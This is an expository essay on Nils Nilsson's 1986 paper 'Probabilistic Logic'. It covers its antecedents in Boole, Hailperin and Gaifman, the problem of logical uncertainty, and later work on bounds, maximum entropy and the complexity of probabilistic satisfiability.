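# Nilsson's "Probabilistic Logic" (1986) and the study of logical uncertainty

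## Probabilities for sentences before 1986

Probabilistic logic is the study of how to assign probabilities to statements and work out what they imply about other statements. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson brought the subject to researchers who wanted programs to reason from premises that were only probably true, in his article "Probabilistic Logic" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1986). He took sentences of ordinary logic, gave each a probability between 0 and 1, and showed how to calculate the range in which the probability of a new sentence must then lie.

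A related problem is what probability someone should give to a mathematical statement that they have neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities as new proofs become available. People now read Nilsson's paper alongside this later research because both assign probabilities to sentences. But such probabilities can express more than one kind of ignorance, and the two works may address different kinds.

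A sentence here is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false. For example, the sentences A, "it is raining and windy", and B, "it is raining", can be marked true or false in four ways. Marking A true and B false is contradictory, since it cannot be raining and windy without raining. Each of the other three is a possible world in Nilsson's sense, which is a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence on a list.

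A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the worlds. Suppose someone gives 0.3 to the world where A and B are both true, 0.2 to the world where only B is true, and 0.5 to the world where neither is. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, so A has probability 0.3 and B has 0.5. Probabilities that all come from one distribution in this way are coherent.

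B would be at least as probable as A however the total was divided among the worlds, because A implies B. Every world where A is true is also a world where B is true, so the sum for B contains every term in the sum for A. The same holds whenever one sentence implies another. This is common sense for sentences about rain and wind, but it causes problems for sentences about mathematics.

### The digit nobody has computed

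Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the 87,653rd digit in the decimal expansion of π. A sensible person who has not computed the digit would say the chance that it is a 7 is one in ten, just as they would say the chance that a coin hidden under a cup landed heads is one half.

The coin is a case of empirical uncertainty, because thinking alone can't settle it and someone has to lift the cup. The digit is a case of logical uncertainty, because the definition of π already fixes it and anyone with enough patience can calculate it without observing anything new. The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together, as when someone knows neither what input a program will receive nor what the program would do with it.

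Coherent probabilities can express empirical uncertainty but almost no logical uncertainty. Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If D is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of D. If D is false, its negation follows, and D must get probability 0. The coherent probability is therefore either 1 or 0, never one in ten, even for someone who has not calculated the digit. By the same argument, every theorem must have probability 1, however long its shortest proof. Doubting the axioms helps only a little, because a theorem must still be at least as probable as the conjunction of the axioms used to prove it.

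This assumption, that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, is called logical omniscience. It also means that further thought cannot change the reasoner's probabilities. On learning a sentence E, a Bayesian changes the probability of any other sentence S to P(S and E) divided by P(E). If E is a theorem, P(E) is already 1 and P(S and E) equals P(S), so the probability of S stays the same. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is a poor description of real mathematicians, who change their opinions after thinking longer and proving something.

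Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, who also suggested a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited resources. They credit Leonard Savage, in 1967, with an early version of the requirement that a reasoner give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10%. Savage also wanted a theory of probability that accounted for the effort of thinking.

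The philosopher Ian Hacking, also in 1967, looked for a repair. A common defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument that if your probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer you bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee you a loss. In the digit example, you are willing to pay or accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if D is true. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket from you if it is a 7 and gains 90 cents. If it is anything else, he sells you the ticket and keeps your 10 cents. Logic alone guarantees your loss, so this counts as a Dutch book, although all you did was fail to compute a digit. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990) with the complaint that one would have to be logically omniscient to escape such a bookmaker.

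Hacking proposed to weaken both the rule and the argument for it. If A implies B, a person would have to make B at least as probable as A only after proving the implication, and the betting test would relax accordingly. This allows a probability of one in ten for the digit, but it also allows 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore object that Hacking's relaxation leaves open what the probabilities should be before the implication is proved, which was the original question. They still describe their own approach as close to his in spirit.

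### From Boole to Gaifman

Mathematicians, meanwhile, had taken coherence for granted and asked what they could calculate from it. In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), George Boole asked when a given set of probabilities for some events is jointly possible, and how high or low the probability of a further event can then be.

The simplest case concerns two events and the chance that both occur. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, count the resulting bounds among the earliest products of the probabilistic logic that Boole and Augustus De Morgan began in the 1850s; Maurice Fréchet gave them a systematic form in 1935. Let the events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. Write x for the probability that both happen, y for the first alone, z for the second alone and w for neither. Then:

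- x + y = 0.7
- x + z = 0.6
- x + y + z + w = 1

Then y = 0.7 − x, z = 0.6 − x and w = x − 0.3. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The given numbers do not narrow it further.

Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that Boole's general problem has this same form. Each combination of events happening or not happening has an unknown probability. Every given probability then provides a linear equation in these unknowns, and the probability one wants is a sum of unknowns to make as small or as large as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with well-understood solution methods. Hailperin also showed that Boole's own algebra amounted to Fourier's procedure for eliminating unknowns from linear inequalities.

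The difficulty is that n events can produce 2ⁿ cells, so twenty events can give more than a million unknowns. According to *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021), a very large body of later research started from Hailperin's formulation and looked for good bounds from smaller, looser versions of the problem.

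Hailperin's cells play the same role as Nilsson's possible worlds, and his linear program gives the kind of bounds that Nilsson later derived geometrically. Nilsson himself noted that linear programming could in principle solve his problem. Hailperin had therefore published the central calculation of the 1986 paper two decades earlier, in the *American Mathematical Monthly*.

Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964 worked on probabilities for the sentences of a logical language. Gaifman's setting was first-order logic, the language of "every" and "some" in which mathematicians usually write their axioms. Yuan gives a compact version of the idea of coherence that came out of this work. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it meets three conditions:

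1. A tautology has probability 1.
2. Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
3. For any sentences S and R, P(S) = P(S and R) + P(S and not R).

The theorem that Yuan credits, with slight hesitation, to Gaifman connects these conditions to models. A model of some axioms is a complete mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. If someone gives every axiom of a theory probability 1, their probabilities are coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over the theory's models such that each sentence's probability is the chance that it is true in a randomly drawn model.

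This result covers infinitely many sentences, whereas Nilsson worked with a finite list. One can still get a distribution over Nilsson's worlds by grouping the models according to which sentences on the list they make true and adding up the probability in each group.

Gaifman's theorem also shows what sort of mathematical doubt a coherent reasoner can have. The usual axioms for the whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, have many different models, and a coherent reasoner can be unsure which of them describes the "true" numbers. The reasoner can therefore be unsure of sentences the axioms do not settle, such as the claim that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction. But the 87,653rd digit of π is the same in every model, so spreading belief over models cannot give any value of that digit a probability of one in ten.

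### Expert systems, and what Nilsson cited

Nilsson came to the subject through expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules and applied them to particular cases. He named MYCIN, which gave medical advice, and PROSPECTOR, which advised on mineral exploration. Both the specialists' rules and the users' data were uncertain, so the programs needed a way to combine uncertain evidence. PROSPECTOR used a method based on Bayes' rule, and Nilsson considered MYCIN's quite similar. He complained that many expert systems still relied on "ad hoc techniques that have little theoretical justification". He had written a 1976 paper with Richard Duda and Peter Hart on Bayesian methods for such systems.

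A designer whose program needs a single probability for both events happening, given their separate probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, might be tempted to improvise. The program could multiply the two to get 0.42, which is correct if the events are independent, or use the smaller figure, 0.6, which is correct if the second event never happens without the first. Both answers fall inside the permitted range, and the specialist has given no information that favours either. Specialists also tended to give probabilities that no distribution could produce, a problem Nilsson described as well known among designers of expert systems.

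Some researchers saw such problems as a reason to abandon probability. Peter Cheeseman replied in *In Defense of Probability* that probability theory, used correctly, was sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty. He argued that many of its critics had mistakenly treated probabilities as frequencies instead of measures of belief. Nilsson thanked Cheeseman for discussions and drew on his earlier work. Nilsson's article is on the same side of the dispute, since it keeps ordinary probability and connects it to ordinary logic.

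Nilsson was concerned with empirical uncertainty. He asked the reader to imagine not knowing which of several possible worlds is the actual one, much as a geologist may not know what lies under a hill. For that purpose, contradictory worlds can in principle be left out without losing anything, and in a paper on expert systems he had little reason to consider uncertainty about mathematical facts such as the digits of π.

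Nilsson's bibliography has 18 entries, none of them by Boole, Hailperin, Łoś, Gaifman, Good, Savage or Hacking. He acknowledged an "extensive mathematical literature" on probabilistic inference but declined to review it, and pointed to eight works, including Rudolf Carnap's on the two concepts of probability and Lotfi Zadeh's on fuzzy logic.

Two of the eight come close to Nilsson's subject. *Logic and Probability* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits Patrick Suppes (1966) with the result that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where the uncertainty of a sentence is 1 minus its probability. If "it will rain" has probability 0.8 and "if it rains, I will get wet" has probability 0.9, their uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.1, so "I will get wet" has a probability of at least 0.7. Nilsson's method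 gives the same lower bound for these premises.

Ernest Adams and Howard Levine refined this limit in 1975 by giving less weight to premises that the argument could do without. In the encyclopedia's example, someone infers "p and (q or r)" from the four premises p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Simply adding these gives a limit of 9/11. But the inference doesn't use s, and it needs only one of q and r. Adams and Levine therefore give p a weight of 1, q and r one half each, and s 0, which lowers the limit to 3/11. Their proof used linear programming, so Nilsson could have found a form of Hailperin's technique through his own references. Nilsson extended their work by bounding the new sentence's probability from above as well as below, and by allowing sentences that did not follow from the premises.

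Nilsson's bibliography does not establish how much of the older mathematics he knew, since he may not have cited all of it. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Stan Rosenschein for pointing out that one need only consider groups of interpretations that agree on the listed sentences. This is the step that leads from Gaifman's models to Nilsson's worlds, and Nilsson and his colleagues seem to have worked it out for themselves.

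## The 1986 paper: from possible worlds to probability bounds

Nilsson called his calculation of a new sentence's probability range "probabilistic entailment", after ordinary entailment, which concerns what must be true if the premises are true.

Nilsson's main example uses the sentences P, P→Q and Q. P might be "there is a fault under this hill" and Q "there is copper under this hill". The sentence P→Q, "if P then Q", is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a geologist gives P a probability of 0.7 and P→Q a probability of 0.9, and wants to know what these imply about the probability of Q.

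### From sentences to worlds

The geologist begins by finding the possible worlds for the whole list, including Q. There are eight ways to mark three sentences true or false, and Nilsson suggested sorting through them with a semantic tree. The tree branches on whether P is true, then on P→Q, then on Q. A path ends as soon as the choices along it contradict each other. If P and P→Q are both true, for instance, Q cannot be false. If P is false, P→Q cannot be false, so that path ends before it reaches Q. Four complete paths survive, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

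| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P→Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nilsson called this grid the matrix V. Each column is a world and each row is a sentence.

All the logical work happens at this stage, before any probabilities are assigned, because whoever builds the tree has to know which combinations are contradictory. If the list held the axioms of arithmetic and a sentence about the 87,653rd digit of π, they would have to compute the digit to know which branch to close. *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic* (2013) objects that Nilsson's consistency requirement is not very natural for applications in AI, and considers a version without it.

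For sentences built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table always settles whether a combination is consistent, but no procedure can always do so in first-order logic. A longer version of the abstract, on the website of Nilsson's former employer SRI International, states this and limits the method to cases where someone can establish consistency. Haddawy and Frisch (2013), in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, describe the result as all or nothing, because the user learns nothing about the new sentence if the search for worlds never finishes.

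### The consistent region

Let p₁ to p₄ be the probabilities of the four worlds. Nilsson put them in a column **P** (bold, to tell it from the sentence P), put the probabilities of the sentences in another column Π, and wrote

Π = V**P**

This writes the sums over worlds for all the sentences at once. The geologist's two numbers, and the requirement that the worlds' probabilities add up to 1, give:

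- p₁ + p₂ = 0.7
- p₁ + p₃ + p₄ = 0.9
- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1

The last two equations give p₂ = 0.1. Then p₁ = 0.6 and p₃ + p₄ = 0.3. Q is true in worlds 1 and 3, so its probability is 0.6 + p₃. Since p₃ can be anything from 0 to 0.3, the probability of Q lies between 0.6 and 0.9. In general,

p(P) + p(P→Q) − 1 ≤ p(Q) ≤ p(P→Q).

Hailperin's linear program would give the same answer, but Nilsson also drew a picture of it. He treated the three sentences' probabilities as the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The columns of V are four of the cube's corners: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,1) and (0,1,0). Each way of distributing probability over the worlds gives a weighted average of these corners. Together, these averages form the convex hull of the corners, the smallest solid without dents that contains them. In this example, the hull is a tetrahedron that fills one sixth of the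 cube.

This tetrahedron is the consistent region, the set of all coherent points. Fixing the probabilities of P and P→Q picks out a vertical line, which crosses it from p(Q) = 0.6 to p(Q) = 0.9.

The picture also suggested a way to handle incoherent probabilities. Suppose the geologist had given P a probability of 0.3 and P→Q a probability of 0.5. P→Q is true whenever P is false, so its probability must be at least 0.7, and the vertical line misses the solid. Nilsson proposed replacing such probabilities with nearby coherent ones, perhaps changing a user's numbers more than an expert's. If an expert had supplied the probability of P→Q and a user that of P, the program could keep P→Q at 0.5 and raise P to 0.5.

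Ordinary logic is the special case in which every premise has probability 1. For example, if P and P→Q both have probability 1, both bounds for Q equal 1. In this case, every world where a premise is false has probability 0. A sentence that is true in all the remaining worlds must therefore have probability 1, and one that is false in all of them must have probability 0. If a sentence is true in some of them and false in others, its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and ordinary logic likewise leaves it undecided.

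Nilsson's second example comes from first-order logic. The premises are ∃y P(y), "something is P", and ∀x[P(x)→Q(x)], "everything that is P is Q". The new sentence is ∃z Q(z), "something is Q". Five worlds survive:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything that is P is Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Something is Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

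World 2 has no counterpart in the first example. One thing may be P without being Q while something else is Q, so "something is Q" can be true even when the general rule is false. With the same inputs of 0.7 and 0.9, world 1 again has probability 0.6, but "something is Q" could also be true in every other world with nonzero probability, so its probability ranges from 0.6 to 1. Nilsson noted that these bounds loosen markedly as the premises become less certain. If both premises have probability 0.5, the probability of "something is Q" can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

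The premises do fix a single value when the new sentence's row in V is a weighted sum of the other rows. Nilsson gave the identity p(Q) = p(P) + p(P→Q) − p(Q→P). If the geologist also gave Q→P a probability of 0.95, Q would have a probability of exactly 0.65.

### Choosing a single number

Nilsson offered two ways to pick a single figure from the range.

One is projection, which approximates Q's row in V by a weighted sum of the rows with known probabilities. Q's row is (1,0,1,0). The known rows are (1,1,0,0) for P, (1,0,1,1) for P→Q, and (1,1,1,1) for a tautology, which has probability 1. No weighted sum of these equals Q's row. The closest in Euclidean distance is (1,0,½,½), which has weights of ½, 1 and −½. Applying the same weights to the probabilities gives an estimate for Q of 0.35 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.75.

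The other is maximum entropy. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger the more evenly the distribution spreads probability over the worlds. Following Cheeseman, Nilsson showed that in the distribution with the highest entropy, each world's probability is a product of factors, one for each given sentence that is true in that world. In the example, the factors are 4 for P, 6 for P→Q and 0.025 for the tautology, which is true in every world. World 1 has probability 4 × 6 × 0.025 = 0.6, world 2 has 0.1, and worlds 3 and 4 have 0.15 each. The probability of Q is again 0.75.

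The two methods can give different answers. For the earlier pair of events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, maximum entropy gives 0.42 for both happening, as if they were independent, while projection gives 0.40. If each event has a probability of 0.1, maximum entropy gives 0.01 and projection gives −0.15, which is not a valid probability. Maximum entropy can't produce such a result because its answer always comes from an actual probability distribution over the worlds.

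The weakness of maximum entropy is that its answer depends on which sentences are on the list. Suppose the geologist adds ¬P∧¬Q∧R, which means "there is no fault, there is no copper and it will rain tomorrow", without assigning it a probability. This sentence can be true only in world 4, which therefore splits into one world with rain and one without. Maximum entropy now divides the 0.3 probability not assigned to worlds 1 and 2 equally among three worlds instead of two. World 3 gets 0.1, and the probability of Q falls from 0.75 to 0.7, although the geologist has learned nothing about faults or copper. The bounds on the probability of Q are still 0.6 and 0.9.

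Adding R by itself would have split every world in two and left the probability of Q at 0.75. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, notes that adding unused vocabulary doesn't change maximum entropy probabilities when the worlds are all the combinations of the basic statements. Nilsson's worlds are combinations of whatever sentences are on the list, so in his version unused vocabulary can change the probabilities.

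Even with basic statements, the choice of vocabulary matters. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider an object we know nothing about. If the only basic statement is "it is colorful", maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If "colorful" means "red, blue or green" and each of these is a basic statement, seven of the eight combinations make the object colorful, so the probability is 7/8. They also prove that the problem extends beyond maximum entropy. Any method that gives the same answers under every redescription and ignores irrelevant information can conclude essentially nothing beyond what the premises entail. Halpern and Koller take this as support for the view that the choice of language itself carries information. On that view, 0.75 may be a reasonable estimate, but it depends partly on how the geologist set up the problem.

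*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* gives an argument for Nilsson's choice. If 70% of a very large number of hills have a fault, and the rule "if P then Q" holds for 90% of the hills, many arrangements fit these figures. If all these arrangements are equally likely, nearly all of them have copper in about half of the hills without a fault. This gives 0.75 again, but the argument depends on whether it is reasonable to treat the arrangements as equally likely.

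### Problems too large to solve exactly

As *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision* (2013) points out, ten sentences can yield a thousand worlds. Nilsson thought that even a dozen or so could make his exact methods impractical. One remedy was to drop premises that share no basic statements with the others or with the new sentence, which does not change the answer. He also proposed an approximation that uses only some of the columns of V:

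1. Round each given probability to 0 or 1, with ½ rounding up.
2. Check whether the new sentence can be true alongside these rounded values, and whether it can be false. Add a column for each case that is consistent.
3. Reverse the rounded values one at a time, then two at a time and so on, starting with the probabilities closest to ½. Each time, add columns as in step 2. Stop when the computer can handle no more.

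In the geologist's example, 0.7 and 0.9 both round to 1. Q must then be true, which gives the column (1,1,1). P's probability is closer to ½, so the program reverses P's truth value next, which adds (0,1,1) and (0,1,0). If the program stops here, the equations have no solution, because P→Q is true in all three columns and so must have probability 1, not 0.9.

One more reversal would add (1,0,0) and restore the exact answer. If the number of columns stays at three, the equations have no solution even when P→Q has a probability of 0.999. Nilsson's argument from continuity, that performance should worsen only gradually as the inputs move away from 0 and 1, is therefore wrong in this case.

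The approximation can also produce an answer that is too precise. For the two events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, reversing one value at a time yields three worlds: both happen, only the first happens, and only the second happens. With only these worlds, the probability of both must be exactly 0.3. The program finds the correct range, 0.3 to 0.6, only if it also includes the world where neither happens. Leaving out worlds can shrink the consistent region but never enlarge it, so probabilities that are consistent with the premises may fall outside the approximate bounds.

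Nilsson acknowledged that he had not tested the method on large examples. He remarked that the full procedure would usually be impractical, but the paper does not prove anything about how hard the exact problem is.

### Adding new information

Nilsson also wanted an expert system to apply general beliefs to a particular case, and he used the ordinary Bayesian rule to do this. If the geologist learns that there is a fault, the probability of copper becomes 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If the geologist instead learns that there is copper, the probability of a fault is known only to lie between 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and 1.

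The 0.86 differs from the 0.9 she gave the rule because P→Q is also true whenever there is no fault. The difference can be much larger. If P has probability 0.1 and P→Q has probability 0.9, then world 2, with a fault and no copper, has probability 0.1. That is the whole probability of P, so on learning that there is a fault she would have to conclude that there is no copper. An expert who says "if there's a fault, there's a 90% chance of copper" almost certainly means the conditional probability, so a program that stored the 90% as the probability of P→Q would record a different claim from the one the expert meant.

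Evidence may also be inconclusive. Suppose a survey raises the probability of a fault from 0.7 to 0.9. Nilsson's rule averages the probability of copper given a fault and the probability given no fault, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This assumes that the survey provides information about copper only through what it reveals about the fault. The fault case contributes about 0.77 to the average. The no-fault case contributes anything from 0 to 0.1, because the original beliefs place no limit on the probability of copper without a fault. The probability of Q is therefore between 0.77 and 0.87.

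The premises can also have probability ranges. Nilsson treated the gap between a sentence's lower and upper probability as a measure of ignorance. A doctor with good evidence that a treatment works in half of all cases can give it a 0.5 probability of working, while a doctor who knows nothing about it should give a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. In the fault and copper example, if the probability of P is between 0.6 and 0.8 and that of P→Q is between 0.85 and 0.95, a rule in Haddawy and Frisch's paper puts the probability of Q between 0.6 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.45 and 0.95.

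Some researchers hoped that probability would account for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, someone might conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Nilsson pointed out that probabilistic entailment does not behave like this, since an additional constraint can only shrink the consistent region. But this holds only for adding constraints on a single distribution, not for conditioning. The geologist's original beliefs put the probability of Q between 0.6 and 0.9, but if she learns that there is no fault, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

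### Whether a probability is a truth value

Nilsson described his system as a generalisation of logic "in which the truth values of sentences can range between 0 and 1", a phrase that caused a long dispute. In ordinary logic, the truth values of A and B determine the truth value of "A and B", but their probabilities do not determine its probability. For a fair coin toss, "heads" and "tails" each have probability ½, so "heads and tails" and "heads and heads" both combine two sentences of probability ½, yet the first has probability 0 and the second has probability ½.

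According to *Logic and Probability*, Alfred Tarski made this objection in 1936 and Ernest Adams repeated it in 1998. *Logic and Probability* also lists Hans Reichenbach and Hugues Leblanc as treating probabilities as generalised truth values, so Nilsson's wording had precedents.

*Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013) explains that fuzzy logic deals with vague statements, such as "the soup is hot", which can be more or less true, whereas probability measures belief in statements that are simply true or false. In fuzzy logic, the degree of truth of "A and B" can be calculated from the degrees of A and B by a fixed rule. One common rule takes the smaller value, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.6. Another, from Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, adds the values and subtracts 1, giving 0.3 (or 0 if the result would be negative). These two rules give the highest and lowest values that probability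 theory allows for "A and B" when the probabilities of A and B are known.

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes much of the controversy to confusing degrees of belief with degrees of truth, a confusion it finds throughout early probabilistic logic. But Nilsson always calculated the probability of a compound sentence from the possible worlds, never from the probabilities of its parts alone. *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic* makes the related point that his probabilities are the joint probabilities of ordinary random variables, so standard probability theory already covers his system.

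Zoran Majkić took up the question in *Probabilistic Logic: Many-valuedness and Intensionality* (2011). He objected that Nilsson had given each sentence two kinds of value, a probability and an ordinary truth value in each world, without defining a formal logic that contained both. He instead defined a sentence's truth value as a pair, made up of the set of worlds where the sentence is true and the probability of that set. In the geologist's example, with maximum entropy, P has the value ({1,2}, 0.7) and Q has the value ({1,3}, 0.75). The two sets share only world 1, which has probability 0.6, so "P and Q" has the value ({1}, 0.6). The values of P and Q therefore determine the value of "P and Q", as in ordinary logic.

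Majkić concluded that probabilistic logic is truth-functional, contrary to the usual opinion. He showed that it can be presented that way, but the presentation depends entirely on the sets of worlds. The numbers 0.7 and 0.75 alone still don't determine 0.6, so Tarski's objection stands. Majkić also proved that the second member of each pair is exactly Nilsson's probability, so his revision changes the method's description but not its results. Majkić (2026), in *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL*, repeats the criticism of Nilsson's wording, but says that probabilities are not truth values themselves and belong to propositions across worlds. Nilsson's equation Π = V**P** already treated them that way.

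## How researchers tested and extended the method

Nilsson expected his exact method to work poorly on large problems, but he did not show how hard those problems were. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) took a yes-or-no question from his paper, which asks whether any distribution over possible worlds gives a set of sentences their stated probabilities. This problem is called probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. A program that solves it can also find the bounds on a new sentence's probability by trying different values and checking which are coherent with the stated probabilities.

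### How hard the problem is

Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that if the probabilities of n sentences are coherent, some distribution with at most n + 1 worlds of positive probability produces them. Such a distribution is easier to check than one that covers a huge number of worlds.

The n probabilities and the requirement that the total be 1 give n + 1 equations. If more than n + 1 worlds have positive probability, there are more unknowns than equations, so one can shift probability among those worlds, while still satisfying every equation, until one world's probability reaches 0. Repeating this leaves at most n + 1 worlds with positive probability. In the geologist's example, maximum entropy gave the four worlds probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15. P and P→Q have the same truth values in worlds 3 and 4, so she can move all of world 4's probability to world 3, which leaves three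 worlds for the two sentences.

A list of n + 1 worlds is therefore a short certificate of coherence, so PSAT is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly when given the right evidence. Ordinary satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of sentences can all be true together, is the special case where every probability is 1. This makes PSAT NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

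Probabilities can also make an easy logical problem hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved this using the problem of colouring a network of dots with three colours so that no two joined dots match. Each dot has three sentences, "this dot is red", "this dot is green" and "this dot is blue", each with probability 1/3. Other sentences, all with probability 1, forbid giving a dot two colours or giving joined dots the same colour. Since a dot's three colours exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, every world with positive probability gives each dot exactly one colour, and so is a valid colouring. Conversely, if a valid colouring exists, rotating its colours produces three worlds, and giving each world probability 1/3 satisfies all the required probabilities.

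None of these sentences involves more than two basic statements. Ordinary satisfiability is easy for such short sentences, but PSAT is still NP-complete.

A program can decide coherence in polynomial time when each sentence involves at most two basic statements and the lines drawn between statements that share a sentence form a tree, with no loops. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A chain of rules such as "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" meets both conditions.

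### Solving it without the whole table

For other cases, Georgakopoulos and colleagues proposed column generation, which stores only a few columns of Nilsson's matrix V and creates more when they would help. Finger and De Bona, in a 2011 paper also called *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, illustrate the problem with three friends who each claim to be at a bar on 60% of nights, although at least two of them are there every night. The version of the method in Finger (2019), *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, works as follows:

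1. Start with four worlds that can reproduce the three claims if one ignores the rule about two friends: nobody is there, only the first friend is, the first two are, or all three are. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.6.
2. Use linear programming to make the total probability of the forbidden worlds as small as possible. The solution also gives each sentence a weight, and these weights show which new worlds would reduce the total further.
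3. Have a satisfiability solver, a program for ordinary logic, look for a world that obeys the rule and would reduce the total. Add it and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the total reaches 0, which means the claims are coherent, or when the solver finds no suitable world, which means they are not.

Here the program adds the world where only the second friend is missing, then the one where only the first is. The forbidden total falls from 0.4 to 0.1. After that, a new world would help only if it had fewer than two friends in the bar, and the rule excludes all of those. The claims are therefore incoherent. This can be confirmed by hand, because the rule means that at least two friends are present on average, but the probabilities in the three claims add up to only 1.8.

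Jaumard, Hansen and Aragão's *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* (1991) reported exact solutions for problems with up to 140 basic statements and 300 clauses, even though there are more than 10⁴² ways to mark 140 statements true or false. Nilsson's worry that exact solutions would be impractical beyond a dozen or so sentences was therefore too pessimistic.

Finger and De Bona's program took 0.76 seconds to find a coherent solution for a problem with 400 basic statements, 400 rules and 50 probabilities, and 29.4 seconds to show that one with 200 statements, 800 rules and 100 probabilities was incoherent. They chose these large examples away from the hardest problems, which occur where coherent and incoherent problems are about equally common. In their tests with 150 statements and 12 probabilities, this was at about 3.9 rules per statement.

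These programs still rely on the satisfiability solver to determine which combinations are contradictory. They save the user from listing every world, but they do not represent uncertainty about whether a world is possible.

### Bounds that improve with time

Nilsson's procedure has to confirm that combinations of truth values are consistent. In first-order logic, a search for proofs will eventually find the contradiction in any inconsistent combination, but it may never confirm that a combination is consistent. Haddawy and Frisch point out that the procedure is therefore not even a semi-decision procedure, which would always find a "yes" answer when there is one but might otherwise run forever.

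Haddawy and Frisch proposed to calculate with rules instead. Their program starts by placing the new sentence's probability between 0 and 1. Each rule derives another interval that must contain it, and the program keeps only the overlap. Suppose the geologist gives these ranges:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| If there is a fault and the rock is old, there is copper | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| There is a fault | 0.7 to 0.8 |
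| The rock is old | 0.8 to 1 |
| If the survey is positive, there is copper | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| The survey is positive | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The first three lines put the probability of copper between 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.3 and 0.9. The last two put it between 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 and 0.8. The overlap is 0.3 to 0.8, which is the best possible answer here. If the geologist had stopped the program after the first calculation, the range 0.3 to 0.9 would still have been correct, and she could have seen which premises it came from.

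The rules do not always give the best bounds. Haddawy and Frisch acknowledged that the rules cannot derive P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) for contradictory A and B, because that requires knowing that A and B are contradictory. Linear programming can find the bounds that the rules miss. Hansen and Perron's *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) used intervals from the rules to speed up column generation, and used column generation to check whether those intervals were the best possible bounds. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) described such combinations as the most efficient algorithms of the time.

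With a small change, Nilsson's own procedure could also provide usable intermediate results. It could start with every combination of true and false, calculate bounds, and drop a combination whenever the proof search shows it to be contradictory. The bounds would be correct throughout, though too wide at first.

A probability interval that narrows with further computation can represent the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not finished thinking. But if the claim is that an uncalculated digit of π has a particular value, the bounds would stay at 0 and 1 until someone calculated the digit, and the method would give no reason to favour a probability of one in ten.

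### Beliefs and statistics

Bacchus raised a different objection in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013), first presented in 1988. He argued that probabilities on sentences do not easily express statistics such as "More than 90% of birds fly." A probability of 0.9 for "Tweety can fly" instead expresses a degree of belief about one bird.

Giving "all birds fly" a probability above 0.9 does not express the claim that most birds fly, because anyone certain that a single flightless bird exists must give that sentence a probability of 0, even if 99% of birds fly. Cheeseman had suggested requiring, for each individual x, that the probability of "x flies" given "x is a bird" be above 0.9. This fails as soon as someone knows of a particular bird, perhaps an ostrich, that probably cannot fly. Cheeseman thought that conditioning on more knowledge would solve the problem. Bacchus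 replied that the requirement concerns the probability given only that x is a bird, so the additional knowledge does not fix it.

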